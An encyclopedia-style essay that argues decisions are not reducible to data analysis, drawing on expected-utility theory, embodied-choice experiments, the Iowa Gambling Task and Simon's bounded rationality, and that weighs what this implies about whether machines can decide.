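# Why decisions are not reducible to data analysis: the embodied, embedded, extended and enactive account of decision-making and its limits for AI

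## Data analysis, decision theory and the 4E view of the mind

4E cognition is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science on which thinking is embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. These views hold that thinking depends on a body, physical and social surroundings, tools and a living agent's own activity, as well as on information processing in the head. Writers who apply them to decision-making argue that data analysis, however good, cannot determine a choice by itself. This matters in practice because companies now sell AI tools that take part in organisations' decisions.

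Data analysis means drawing estimates or predictions from recorded observations by a stated or learned procedure. Examples include a surgeon counting the results of past operations and a machine-learning program finding a pattern in a million scans. A prediction is an estimate, often a probability, of something that nobody has yet observed. A decision settles what to do. Herbert Simon, who helped to found both AI and the modern study of organisations, defined it as choosing between alternatives. *Making Choices Rational*, an article on AI and organisations, describes the process in Simon's work as three steps: listing the alternatives, working out what follows from each (the step that involves prediction), and comparing the consequences.

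### The expected-utility rule

Decision theory, which studies how an agent's choices should fit with her beliefs and values, has a standard rule for the comparison. Take each outcome that an option might have, multiply its probability by its utility (a number for how good the agent finds it), add up the products, and choose the option with the largest sum:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome) × u(outcome)

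The best-known version comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with states of the world, which the agent cannot control, and treated an option as an assignment of one outcome to each state. For instance, walking without an umbrella assigns a miserable walk to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather. The rule therefore takes options, states, probabilities and utilities as given. The organisation theorist James March wrote, in a passage that appears in *Making Choices Rational*, that the model in its fullest form assumes the chooser already knows all the alternatives, how likely their consequences are and what each consequence is worth to her.

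Suppose an operation on a painful hand has a 0.9 chance of ending the pain and a 0.1 chance of leaving the patient without fine control of the fingers. A surgeon gives these figures to both a violinist and a clerk.

| | Pain ends (probability 0.9) | Fine control lost (probability 0.1) | Expected utility of surgery | Utility of living with the pain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Declines |
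| Clerk | 1 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.6 | Accepts |

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to give meaning to ratings such as 0.95, which can otherwise seem arbitrary. The violinist's rating of 0.95 for living with the pain means that she finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.95 chance of a full cure and a 0.05 chance of losing fine control. The surgeon offers only a 0.9 chance of a cure, so she declines the operation.

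The clerk's zero stands for something worse than losing fine control, such as losing the hand. Each person's scale has its own zero and unit, so utilities cannot be compared between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. The clerk's 0.94 and the violinist's 0.90 therefore do not show that surgery is worth more to him than to her. Stretching or shifting one person's scale, however, does not change any of that person's choices. If the clerk's zero is set at the loss of fine control, as the violinist's is, his rating for living with the pain becomes one third and his rating for surgery becomes 0.9, the same as hers. The surgical record supplies the 0.9. Whether that is enough to choose surgery depends on the patient's rating for living with the pain, which is 0.95 for the violinist and about 0.33 for the clerk, and no study of surgical outcomes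 contains that rating.

Data still matter a good deal. If another surgeon cured 97 patients out of 100, the violinist should accept, given her own ratings. But even estimating the probability takes some judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer with comprehensive weather statistics for her region, who must still decide how far to trust the way they were collected and whether they apply to the day of her climb. A patient faces the same questions about a success rate based on operations on other people's hands.

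An analyst might treat utilities as data too, by inferring them from a person's choices. Some economists identify a person's preferences with her dispositions to choose, and Savage proved that preferences which satisfy his axioms, over a rich enough set of acts, determine both her probabilities and her utilities (apart from the zero and the unit of the utility scale). A long record of the violinist's choices might therefore yield the 0.95. But that valuation would come from her, and somebody would still have to decide that it should govern, rather than the surgeon's or the insurer's, and establish that she has not changed her mind since.

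### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage meant his theory only for small worlds, where the decision-maker can list all the states, options and outcomes of a problem beforehand, and not for large worlds, where she cannot. He illustrated the difference with two proverbs, saying that one can always look before one leaps in a small world, but that a large world has some bridges one can cross only on coming to them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside small worlds.

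The restriction follows because the axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with each other. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected people to start from gut feelings, ask what they would believe if they learned one thing or another, and revise until their answers were consistent. Savage did this himself after meeting the economist Maurice Allais in Paris and giving inconsistent answers to his choice problems. The rule applies only after this revision, which requires a person to form a view of every contingency in advance.

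Savage's own examples of problems beyond this reach were planning a picnic and playing chess, in a passage that his son Sam Savage (2020) quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*. The two fail for different reasons. The rules of chess fix every position that could arise, but there are too many for anyone to go through, whereas a picnic has no complete list of possibilities. More computing power helps with chess but does little for the picnic, because searching the listed options faster does not add unlisted ones.

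The surgery table is a small world with two options. In a real consultation, there may be other options that the patient has not heard of, such as a splint or an injection, or has not considered, such as teaching instead of performing. Somebody has to decide what the problem is, which features matter and which options exist. This work is called framing, and it comes before any multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys decision-theoretic models of agents who suspect that they have overlooked something and reserve some probability for it, for example by considering how often they have been surprised in the past. Reserving probability in this way may make the violinist more cautious, but it does not identify the splint as an option.

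Small models can still be useful. Sam Savage compares them to paper aeroplanes, which can help people learn about aerodynamics even though nobody could cross an ocean in one. He objects to critics who would replace probabilistic models with narrative alone, but agrees with them that it is naive to model a large world the way one models a small one.

### Computation, representation and the four Es

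The argument so far concerns what a decision needs, and it would hold for any kind of decider. The 4E views are about how people think, and they challenge the traditional view in cognitive science, which combines computation with representation. Computation is the step-by-step transformation of symbols or states by a procedure that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, could carry out. A representation is an inner state that stands for something else, as a mark on a map stands for a church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* summarises the traditional view as holding that mental processes are computational processes and the brain is the computer.

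Viale and Gallagher (2026), in *Enactive Problem Solving and Chatbot Architectures*, describe how this picture absorbed decision theory. Perception and memory replaced information about the world, mental representations replaced states, feelings of liking and disliking replaced utilities, and the mind was supposed to calculate expected utility. From the 1950s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his successors used bets and lotteries to measure how far people departed from maximising expected utility. The mathematics had never required this psychology. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose choices satisfy their axioms can be represented as if she maximised expected utility, but their proof does not establish what goes on in her when she chooses.

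According to Newen and Gallagher's *4E Cognition* (2026), the label "4E" dates from academic meetings in 2006 and 2007 and brought together lines of work that had begun separately in the 1980s and 1990s. They show how all four notions apply to a single case, a blind person finding their way with a white cane.

Cognition is embodied when the body's build, movements and feelings shape it or form part of it. The idea owes much to the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's work on perception. On the weak version, the brain areas that handle sensation and movement also take part in higher thought, such as understanding a sentence. On the strong version, the rest of the body also takes part, through posture, the gut and emotional arousal. For example, someone who uses a cane to navigate would have to relearn how to do so if the arm holding it became shorter.

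Cognition is embedded when it depends causally on physical and social surroundings that remain outside the mind, as when a cane user relies on ridged paving at a crossing. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation on a United States Navy ship, is a classic source. However, Hutchins treated the crew, charts and instruments as one cognitive system, which is also close to the extended view.

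Extended cognition goes further and counts some things outside the body as parts of the thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed this in "The Extended Mind" (1998), with the example of a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook serves as his memory. Newen and Gallagher use a car to explain how this differs from embedding. The motor is part of what makes it a car, whereas fuel only keeps it running, and a car with an empty tank is still a car. On the extended view, the cane is part of the thinking in the way the motor is part of the car.

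Enactivists hold that cognition arises from a living agent's activity, which makes its surroundings matter to it. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactivists also draw on the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, an action that the surroundings make possible for an agent with a given body and skills. A chair affords sitting to an adult. A blind person's use of a cane changes what the street affords them.

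These schools disagree about representation. According to weak embodiment, representations are in the brain, but some have a bodily format. Many defenders of the extended mind also accept representations, but think they can spread across brain, body and tools. Radical enactivists hold that basic cognition, such as catching a ball, involves no representations at all. They then have to explain complex abilities without representations, which Newen and Gallagher call the scaling-up problem, and they include decision-making among those abilities. One enactivist answer is that representational content enters at this level through language and shared social practices. The debate is open, so the most radical form of the 4E view is least secure when explaining a considered choice such as the violinist's.

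### Three claims and the gaps between them

"Decisions are not reducible to data analysis" can mean at least three things. The *missing-inputs claim* is that data and predictions alone do not determine a decision, because a decision also needs options, goals and values. The *human-process claim* is that people do not decide solely by computing over inner representations. The *machine-limit claim* is that no computing system can make a decision in the full sense.

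The surgery example establishes the missing-inputs claim about as firmly as an example can, but it does not support the human-process claim. Someone could hold that the violinist's brain stores her ratings and the surgeon's figure as inner representations and multiplies them. On that account, she reaches her choice by computation alone, even though the data do not determine it. The example also does not show that machines cannot decide. A programmer can type in both patients' ratings, and a few lines of code will return "decline" for one and "accept" for the other. One might object that the program only carries out decisions the patients had in effect already made. That may be right, but the objection depends on a view of what deciding requires, and the gap between data and choice does not provide that view.

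The machine-limit claim also doesn't follow from the human-process claim because there may be other ways to do what people do. A child may add on her fingers, for example, but a pocket calculator adds without any. One would have to show that deciding requires whatever people use besides computation, and that no computing system could have it. The second condition looks doubtful for bodies and tools, since engineers can give a computer both. The more ambitious arguments therefore rest instead on the claims that no procedure can compute what is relevant and that a decider must have something at stake.

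The machine-limit claim does, however, entail the human-process claim, provided that people do decide. If human deciding were nothing but computation over inner representations, a computer that ran the same computation would decide too, and the machine-limit claim would be false. A defender of the machine-limit claim therefore has to establish the human-process claim and a good deal more. Not every 4E theorist is committed to the human-process claim. Gallagher, in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* (2023), points out that most, but not all, versions of embodied cognition reject the idea that thought is computation in the head. Weak embodiment adds bodily content to the computation but keeps the computation in the head.

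### Where options and utilities come from

Decision theorists have a good answer to the complaint that their rule leaves out what people care about. Utility measures whatever the agent values, and an outcome may include anything that matters to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the description of an outcome can record that an act involved a lie, and even that the agent herself told it. If the violinist dreads the end of her life as a musician more than the loss of income, her utility of zero already reflects that.

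Absolute prohibitions are hard to fit into this answer. If a ban on killing the innocent takes priority over everything else, it has strange implications under risk, because very many acts carry some tiny chance of killing someone. A deeper worry is that a theorist who may put anything into the outcomes can redescribe almost any pattern of choice so that it obeys the rule, and then the rule can no longer show that someone has chosen badly.

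In reply, 4E theorists grant that utilities can cover any value, but point out that expected-utility theory does not explain how an agent came to have her utilities or her options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the theory cannot describe the reasons behind a preference, and reports a proposal by Franz Dietrich and Christian List to add them by making preferences depend on the properties an agent perceives in each option. That still leaves the question of why she perceives those properties. Viale and Gallagher start from Simon's observation that people frame problems, set goals and develop alternatives before they evaluate anything. They add that the actions a body can perform or simulate influence both the range of options and the value a person attaches to them. The violinist, for example, may gain a third option by trying a passage with a different fingering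 and discovering that it hurts less.

A decision theorist can accept all this and keep the rule, because a theory of consistent choice doesn't have to explain where preferences come from. Simon's own career is another reason not to read too much into the rejoinder. He insisted that framing comes before choice, but he and Allen Newell also built the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that was meant to turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones by explicit rules. He thought computation could do the framing. Showing that he was wrong about people requires evidence that movement, feeling and surroundings play a part in forming their options and values.

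## The body's part in choosing: movement and feeling

The standard laboratory model of a quick decision gives movement no part in forming the choice. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence for one of two answers until she has enough, and only then moves to report it. In a common task, she watches a patch of dots and judges whether they drift to the left or the right. Many of the dots jump about at random, so any one moment is poor evidence and she does better by adding up many moments. Her running total is a quantity x, which changes according to

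dx = v dt + s dW

Here dx is the change in x over a very short time dt. The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and it rises with the share of dots that move together. The term dW is a random step with an average of zero and a variance of dt, and s sets the size of the noise. The total starts at zero, and she answers "left" if it reaches a threshold b or "right" if it reaches −b.

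Without noise, x would reach the correct threshold after b/v seconds every time. With noise, the same dots produce fast answers on some trials and slow ones on others, and she sometimes makes errors because x hits the wrong threshold first. A higher b makes her slower and more accurate. Lepora and Pezzulo (2015), in *Embodied Choice*, point out that this procedure gives the best trade-off between time and errors only if the response itself takes no time. A hand takes time to reach a button, and a person who waits for x to hit the threshold before moving wastes time she could have spent reaching.

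### Preparing several actions at once

Animals often cannot put off a decision. When a footballer decides which teammate to pass to, his options appear and disappear as he and the other players run. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier call such choices embodied decisions, because the layout of the surroundings at each moment defines the options and their drawbacks, and both keep changing while the agent acts. They contrast these decisions with the choices between lotteries that economists study, where a person acts only to report what they have decided.

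In *Cortical mechanisms of action selection* (2007), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed a mechanism for these cases. He argues that an animal constantly has to select among the actions open to it and specify how to carry them out. On his affordance competition hypothesis, the brain begins to prepare several available actions at the same time. These half-prepared actions compete, and other brain regions favour one or another according to the animal's needs and knowledge. The decision consists in one action prevailing while the others fade. On the usual view, by contrast, the brain builds a picture of the world, decides, and then plans a movement.

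Recordings from monkeys fit this well. When a monkey knew it would have to reach for one of two targets but not yet which one, cells in its dorsal premotor cortex, a region that prepares arm movements, were active for both reaches. Once the monkey learned which target was correct, activity for that reach grew. However, such monkeys train for a long time, and the training might have produced this pattern.

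Caruana, Uithol and colleagues (2014), in *How action selection can be embodied*, looked for the same competition in people who had practised for less than two minutes. They studied six patients with epilepsy whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to prepare for surgery. Each patient saw a central arrow and pressed a left or right button to match it. The symbols on either side were arrows pointing the same way or the opposite way, or neutral squares. Patients responded about 50 milliseconds more slowly with opposing arrows than with matching ones, a delay that psychologists usually explain as competition between the two responses.

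Some recording sites in the premotor cortex became active within 100 milliseconds, whatever the arrows showed, but a later burst of activity depended on the arrows. Each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, so left-hemisphere sites help move the right hand. When the correct answer required the left hand but the surrounding arrows pointed the other way, these sites were unusually active between 300 and 450 milliseconds, then fell quiet just before the left hand moved. This pattern is consistent with the brain starting to prepare the wrong hand and then suppressing it.

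All seven sites with this later effect were in a single patient, so the result needs repeating. Caruana and colleagues also concede that the early burst could reflect general readiness in people told to respond fast, which would fit the older picture. Experiments that temporarily disable these regions give stronger evidence that they take part in choosing. *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency* (Christopoulos and Schrater, 2015) cites several such studies as showing that regions involved in planning eye and arm movements have a causal role in decisions between actions.

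### Deciding on the way to the target

Hand-tracking studies show the timing more directly. In a typical study, participants see a string of letters and move a computer mouse to one of two corners of the screen to say whether it is a word. They start moving almost at once, often head between the two corners, and curve towards one of them as they go, with a larger curve for harder items. If they decided before moving, each path would run straight to one corner.

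When someone reaches along a path between two targets, they might be averaging two prepared movements, or they might have planned a single movement down the middle to keep both options open. The Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action* describes reaches of this kind and calls affordance competition "influential, but largely untested". *Motor Planning Flexibly Optimizes Performance under Uncertainty about Task Goals* (Aaron Wong and Adrian Haith, 2017) reports evidence for the single-movement explanation. People took the middle course when they had time to correct it, and aimed straight at one target when they had to move fast. Early movement therefore shows that people deliberate while they move, but the middle path does not establish that two complete plans are competing.

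People also change their minds in mid-reach. In *A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates* (2021), a study of judgements about moving dots, participants reversed direction on 7.6% of difficult trials and 1.3% of easy ones, and about 61% of the reversals on difficult trials corrected a mistake. Reversals happen even when the dots vanish as soon as the hand moves. Information takes roughly 400 milliseconds to pass from the eye to the hand, so the last part of what people saw has not yet affected their choice when the hand sets off, but they can still use it to correct themselves.

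The findings so far show that thought continues during movement, but not that movement affects thought. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* (Burk, Ingram and colleagues, 2014) tested whether it does. To be as accurate as possible, a person should use all the leftover evidence and switch whenever the total favours the other side. People used only some of it and required more than a bare majority before switching. Burk and colleagues suspected that this was due to the effort of redirecting the arm, so they varied the distance between the targets, placing them at angles of 15, 30 or 45 degrees. Participants changed their minds less often when the targets were further apart. In the best-fitting model, they required more evidence for a switch and spent less time considering one. Only four people took part, though each completed about 2,000 trials per condition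 after weeks of training, so the effect is better established for those four than for people in general.

Effort also affects the first choice. Marcos, Cos and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions*, asked people to judge the direction of moving dots by reaching to targets that differed slightly in how hard they were to reach. Participants favoured the easier reach as if an extra 6.6% of the dots had been moving that way. Nobody had asked them to save effort, and the bias made them less accurate. *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions* (2025) reports that participants needed more evidence before choosing the option that took more effort to reach. The nearer button was moved from one side to the other, so a general preference for one hand or side could not explain the result.

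Expected-utility theory can accommodate this by counting effort against an option's value. The harder question is whether a person can work out that effort before she moves. Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, had participants choose a path to a target where some parts earned more than others, and pushed their arms during the reach. Whether people then switched depended on where the hand was and how fast it was moving, and they switched less when resisting the push would have taken more effort. They could not have worked out that effort before moving, because it depended on the hand's position and speed during the reach.

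Suppose a target on the left is worth 10 points and takes 4 points of effort to reach, while one on the right is worth 8 and takes 1.

| | Left: value − cost | Right: value − cost | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving | 10 − 4 = 6 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Right |
| After drifting left | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 − 3 = 5 | Left |

The hand might drift left because the larger prize attracted it early on, or because something nudged it. Either way, the movement has changed which option is better, even though the prizes are the same. The person is not necessarily better off for having drifted. If the drift lost her 2 points, she ends with 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, one point less than if she had gone right from the start. But once she has drifted, she can't recover those 2 points, so continuing left is the sensible choice.

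### Models in which movement feeds back into the choice

Lepora and Pezzulo built this feedback into the drift-diffusion model. They simulated four versions of a task in which a person moves a mouse to one of two targets, and compared the simulated paths with recordings from the word-recognition task. Their measures included the area between the path and a vertical line below the chosen target, which grows when the hand strays towards the other target, and the average starting direction, in degrees from straight ahead.

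| | How choice and movement relate | Area | Starting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | The hand moves only after x reaches a threshold | 0.75 | 34° |
| Model 2 | As in Model 1, but later evidence can redirect the hand | 0.91 | 21° |
| Model 3 | The hand moves from the start, towards a point that shifts with x | 1.25 | 2° |
| Model 4 | As in Model 3, and being near a target counts in its favour | 1.06 | 7° |
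| People | | 1.03 | 6° |

Model 4 is the embodied choice model. If positive numbers favour the left target, it replaces the evidence x with

x + g × (d_right − d_left) / (d_right + d_left)

where d_left and d_right are the distances from the hand to each target, and g sets how much position matters. The added term is zero when the hand is equally far from both targets, and reaches g when the hand arrives at the left one. Lepora and Pezzulo set g at four times the threshold b, which makes the effect of position strong. A hand 6 centimetres from the left target and 10 from the right gains 4b × 4/16 = b, as much as all the evidence that Model 1 needs for a decision. The model therefore commits itself more and more firmly as the hand approaches a target, and the decision ends when the hand gets there.

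This commitment allows faster responses but leads to more errors. In the simulations, Models 2 and 3 took at least 1.2 seconds on average and made errors on at most about 12% of trials. Model 4 could respond in 1 to 1.2 seconds, but with errors on 12% to 25% of trials. That trade-off may suit a lion that will lose both gazelles if it hesitates, but it doesn't suit someone with time to spare.

Model 4 comes closest to the human paths, but Lepora and Pezzulo accept that existing data "cannot clearly adjudicate between the models". The measures depend on how much noise the simulations include, and Model 4 had a faster average response than the others. O'Connell and colleagues (2018) warn more generally that models of evidence accumulation that work quite differently can predict almost the same behaviour, so a good fit to people's choices and response times may not show which model is right.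 The tracking data are fairly strong evidence against Model 1 as an account of this task, but only weak evidence for Model 4 over Model 3.

*Embodied decisions as active inference* (Priorelli, Stoianov and Pezzulo, 2025) models similar behaviour using a different theory. According to active inference, an organism constantly predicts what its senses will register. When a prediction fails, the organism can revise its beliefs (perception) or change the world to match the prediction (action). Both reduce free energy, which is an upper limit on how surprising the sensory input is given the organism's model of the world.

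Their simulated agent has a three-jointed arm and two targets. Fifteen dots appear one by one in the left or right target, and the agent has to reach for the one that will have received more dots by the end. After each dot, it adds up its previous belief in each target, the evidence from the new dot, and k times the evidence from its own hand movement, then rescales the results into probabilities. The last term makes this an embodied model. When the agent's hand is heading left, it treats the movement as evidence that left is correct, much as an onlooker would. Setting k to zero removes this effect.

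With the effect in place, the agent changed its mind on 29 of 100 evenly balanced trials when the targets were close together, 20 at a medium distance and 8 when they were far apart. Burk and colleagues found the same pattern in people, although the agent never calculates effort. Movements toward the targets differ more when the targets are far apart, so the agent's own movement is stronger evidence of which one it is pursuing. Priorelli and colleagues also found that the embodied agents made better use of their time than an agent that decided first and then moved. When the early dots were misleading, however, an agent that learned from its own movement could commit to the wrong target and ignore later evidence. The model shows that such a mechanism could produce the human pattern, but whether it does is still unknown because Priorelli and colleagues have not yet fitted the model to individual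 people's data.

### Feeling and the Iowa Gambling Task

If the violinist's body has a part in her decision about surgery, it is more likely to be through feeling than through movement. She is not choosing between two reaches, so the effort of moving her arm will hardly affect her answer. The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known case for the role of feeling in decisions in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He had studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They kept their intelligence and memory but made disastrous choices about money, work and other people. One of them spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment, then calmly accepted one as soon as Damasio suggested it.

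According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, such patients can reason about options but have lost the feelings that normally narrow them down. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for instance with a faster heartbeat or a tightening gut. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that reaction to the kind of situation that led to it. When a similar option comes up later, the link revives the bodily state, and the person feels uneasy about the option before she has worked out its consequences. Damasio called these revived states somatic, or bodily, markers. He allowed that the brain can also simulate the state without involving the body, which he called the "as-if" loop.

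In *Insensitivity to Future Consequences following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1994), Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, to test such patients. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
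|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tended to move to C and D as the game went on, while the patients kept returning to A and B. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues added a measure of skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They also stopped the game at intervals to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. Before the healthy players could report even a hunch, they began to sweat when about to choose from a bad deck and started to avoid those decks. Three of them could never explain the game but still chose well. The patients showed no anticipatory response, and three of them kept choosing from the bad decks even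 after working out which ones they were.

If these results hold, they bear directly on how people decide. The healthy players' bodies seemed to guide their choices before they knew why, while the three patients had the relevant knowledge but it didn't affect their choices in the usual way.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, challenged the first of these points. They suspected that broad questions such as "what is going on in this game?" had missed much of what players knew. They asked players to rate each deck, estimate its average payout, and name the deck they would pick if they could keep only one. Players who chose well nearly always had conscious knowledge that would justify their choices, so their behaviour gave no reason to think that an unconscious bodily signal was guiding them.

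Maia and McClelland offered another explanation for the patients' poor choices. The first few cards in decks A and B bring large wins and no losses, so a player learns to like these decks and must later unlearn it. Damage to the ventromedial region might impair that reversal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) tested this idea by rearranging the cards so that the losses in the bad decks came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. This result is hard to explain if the patients lacked a general ability to feel that an option is bad.

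Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis had never required the markers to be unconscious. They added that patients who know the right choice but make the wrong one are still a problem for any theory that treats knowledge as enough for choosing well. This is a fair reply to the questionnaire results. The results with rearranged decks are more damaging to the hypothesis, although a defender can say that a bodily warning is exactly what a person needs to give up a deck that used to pay.

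Later studies of the task gave mixed results. Ian Tomb and colleagues (2002) altered the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players chose those decks and sweated more before doing so, which suggests that the skin response depends more on the size of the stakes than on whether the deck is bad. Helen Steingroever and colleagues (2013) found in a review that many healthy players prefer decks with rare losses, including the bad deck B, so choosing from a bad deck is weaker evidence of impairment than the original studies implied. Boban Simonovic and colleagues (2019) found in a meta-analysis that players with stronger anticipatory responses tended to do better, but the association was modest and does not show that the sweating helped them.

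The most direct test is to study people who lack signals from the body. Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) found that people whose spinal cord injuries cut off much of the feedback from below the neck performed normally on the task. Damasio can answer that some signals still reach the brain through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, or that the as-if loop takes over. The second answer protects the hypothesis but weakens the 4E view. If the brain can simulate the bodily state and choose just as well, the rest of the body isn't needed at the moment of choice, and only the weak version of embodiment remains.

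Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Narayanan Kandasamy, Sarah Garfinkel and colleagues studied 18 male high-speed futures traders in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor* (2016). They asked each man to count his heartbeats without feeling for his pulse, then compared his count with a recording of his heartbeat. The traders averaged about 78 on a scale where 100 is perfect, while 48 other men averaged about 67. Traders with better scores made more money and had lasted longer in the job.

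Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that traders who sense their bodies well can make better use of gut feelings about risk. But the study measured its 18 male traders only once, so it cannot show whether sensing the body leads to profit or whether years of successful trading change how people perform on the test. The test is also questionable, because Olivier Desmedt and colleagues (2018) found that scores fell sharply when they told people to report only heartbeats they had actually felt. Many ordinary scores must therefore include guesses based on knowledge of a typical pulse, and traders may score well because they are good at estimating numbers.

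### Whether the brain contains a decision process

The evidence about movement is stronger than the evidence about feeling. It supports fairly well the modest conclusion that, in fast choices between actions, people start acting before they have finished deciding, and the state of the body during the action affects what they choose. This is a weak version of the human-process claim, which holds that people do not decide solely by computing over inner representations.

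It is weak partly because every model described above is itself computational. Lepora and Pezzulo's simulations ran on ordinary computers, and Priorelli and colleagues call active inference "a computational theory". Their agent's beliefs about the targets and its own hand are inner representations on any usual definition. A defender of the traditional view can accept all the data and say that the position of the hand is one more input to the calculation. Enactivists complain that such models still contain a central decider. The 4E theorist's best response is that in Model 4 the decision ends when the hand arrives, so the movement is part of the decision process and not only an input to it. That seems right about the model, but the rest of the process is still computation over internally accumulated evidence.

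Caruana and colleagues go further and argue that the competing actions in the premotor cortex are not representations, because they change continuously and have no fixed content. This does not follow, since the needle of a fuel gauge also moves continuously and still represents how much petrol is in the tank.

Tom James (2025), in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, concludes far more radically that the brain contains no decision process. James, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, starts from physicalism, which he takes to imply that only physical things can cause physical things. Bodily actions are physical, but he argues that decisions are mental and therefore not physical, because a decision is a description of what the nervous system is doing. It follows that decisions cannot cause actions. In his account, activity in the nerves causes both, and they occur together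 so regularly that decisions seem to cause actions.

James borrows an analogy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person can move an object's centre of gravity only by moving some part of the object. Similarly, on James's account, a decision changes only when the underlying activity does. He does not deny that people make decisions. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he says that the word "decision" is useful for describing behaviour, but that it is a mistake to infer a matching process inside the brain.

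James describes a robot whose behaviour can look decided without such a process. It has a few simple reflexes, such as turning towards a target when it senses one and backing away after a collision. In an ordinary space it wanders. When its builders hid the targets in alcoves along the walls, it began to follow the walls, as if it had worked out a strategy. Nobody had given it a rule for following walls, or any component for choosing one.

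The weak step in James's argument is from "mental" to "not physical". Many physicalists hold that a decision is a physical process in the brain, described in other terms. If so, it can cause an arm to move without violating the laws of physics. Temperature is a high-level description of moving molecules, and an engineer can correctly say that a rise in temperature made a thermostat switch off the heating. James's argument would seem to rule out that explanation too. Philosophers have long debated this difficulty as the problem of causal exclusion, but neuroscientists can study which brain activity leads to which choice without settling it.

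The robot supports a narrower point, that orderly behaviour does not prove that an inner component plans it. That is a good reason to be cautious about naming a brain area after whatever a person is doing when it becomes active. Whether people work like the robot is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of choice. The main rival to affordance competition is the "goods-based" view, on which the brain compares the values of options in the abstract before movement plays any part. *A Biologically Plausible Computational Theory for Value Integration and Action Selection* (2015), which favours competition between actions, grants that the goods-based view can explain a choice such as where to have dinner. Shadlen and Kiani (2013), who also work on judgements about moving dots, argue that a process is cognitive because it is free from the immediate demands of sensing and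 acting, which leaves room for deliberation and planning.

James's argument would also do little to show that machines cannot decide. If people make decisions, in the only sense there is, without a decider inside them, then a robot's lack of one is no reason to say that it makes no decisions. James also excludes tasks that involve long stretches of reasoning, which would include the violinist's weeks of thinking about her hand.

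## Surroundings and tools as parts of a decision

During those weeks the violinist will probably write lists, talk to friends, look up recovery times and try a splint. 4E theorists make two claims about such aids. On the embedded thesis, these aids influence her decision from outside her mind, while on the extended thesis, some of them are part of the system that makes the decision.

The difference between the embedded and extended accounts matters more for an AI system that someone consults every day than for a list or a splint, where it may seem academic. An embedded theorist can say that the person decides and the system influences her, perhaps heavily, while an extended theorist may have to say that the system is part of what decides.

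### Bounded rationality and Simon's scissors

The embedded thesis has a long history in the study of decisions, mostly thanks to Herbert Simon. He argued that people's rationality is bounded because they lack the knowledge, time and computing power to compare every option. Instead, they look for one that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, can't know what offers will arrive next month, but she can set a price, accept the first offer that reaches it, and lower the price if none does.

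In 1990 Herbert Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with one blade being the structure of the task and its surroundings and the other the actor's capacity to compute. Studying only one of them cannot explain the behaviour. For example, a house seller is sensible to take the first good offer if buyers withdraw their offers within a day. If they will wait a month, she would do better to collect several offers and take the highest. The better rule depends on the market, even though her mind is the same in both cases.

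Simon also used the image of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is winding and hard to describe, but that complexity comes from the beach rather than the ant. Simon thought that the apparent complexity of human behaviour likewise comes largely from people's surroundings. Viale, Gallagher and Gallese (2023), in *Bounded rationality, enactive problem solving, and the neuroscience of social interaction*, consider this view closely aligned with 4E cognition. It fits the embedded thesis but does not support the extended one, since the beach explains the ant's path without being part of the ant.

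Simon described the mind's part in bounded rationality as computation and mostly left out the body. Embodied bounded rationality is a proposal to include it, and *Embodied bounded rationality* (Gallagher, Viale and Gallese, 2023) brings together twelve articles on the subject. In Viale and colleagues' version, a person's body, skills and mood limit her options, and so do social rules, because she may be able to do something but not feel like it, or feel that she shouldn't.

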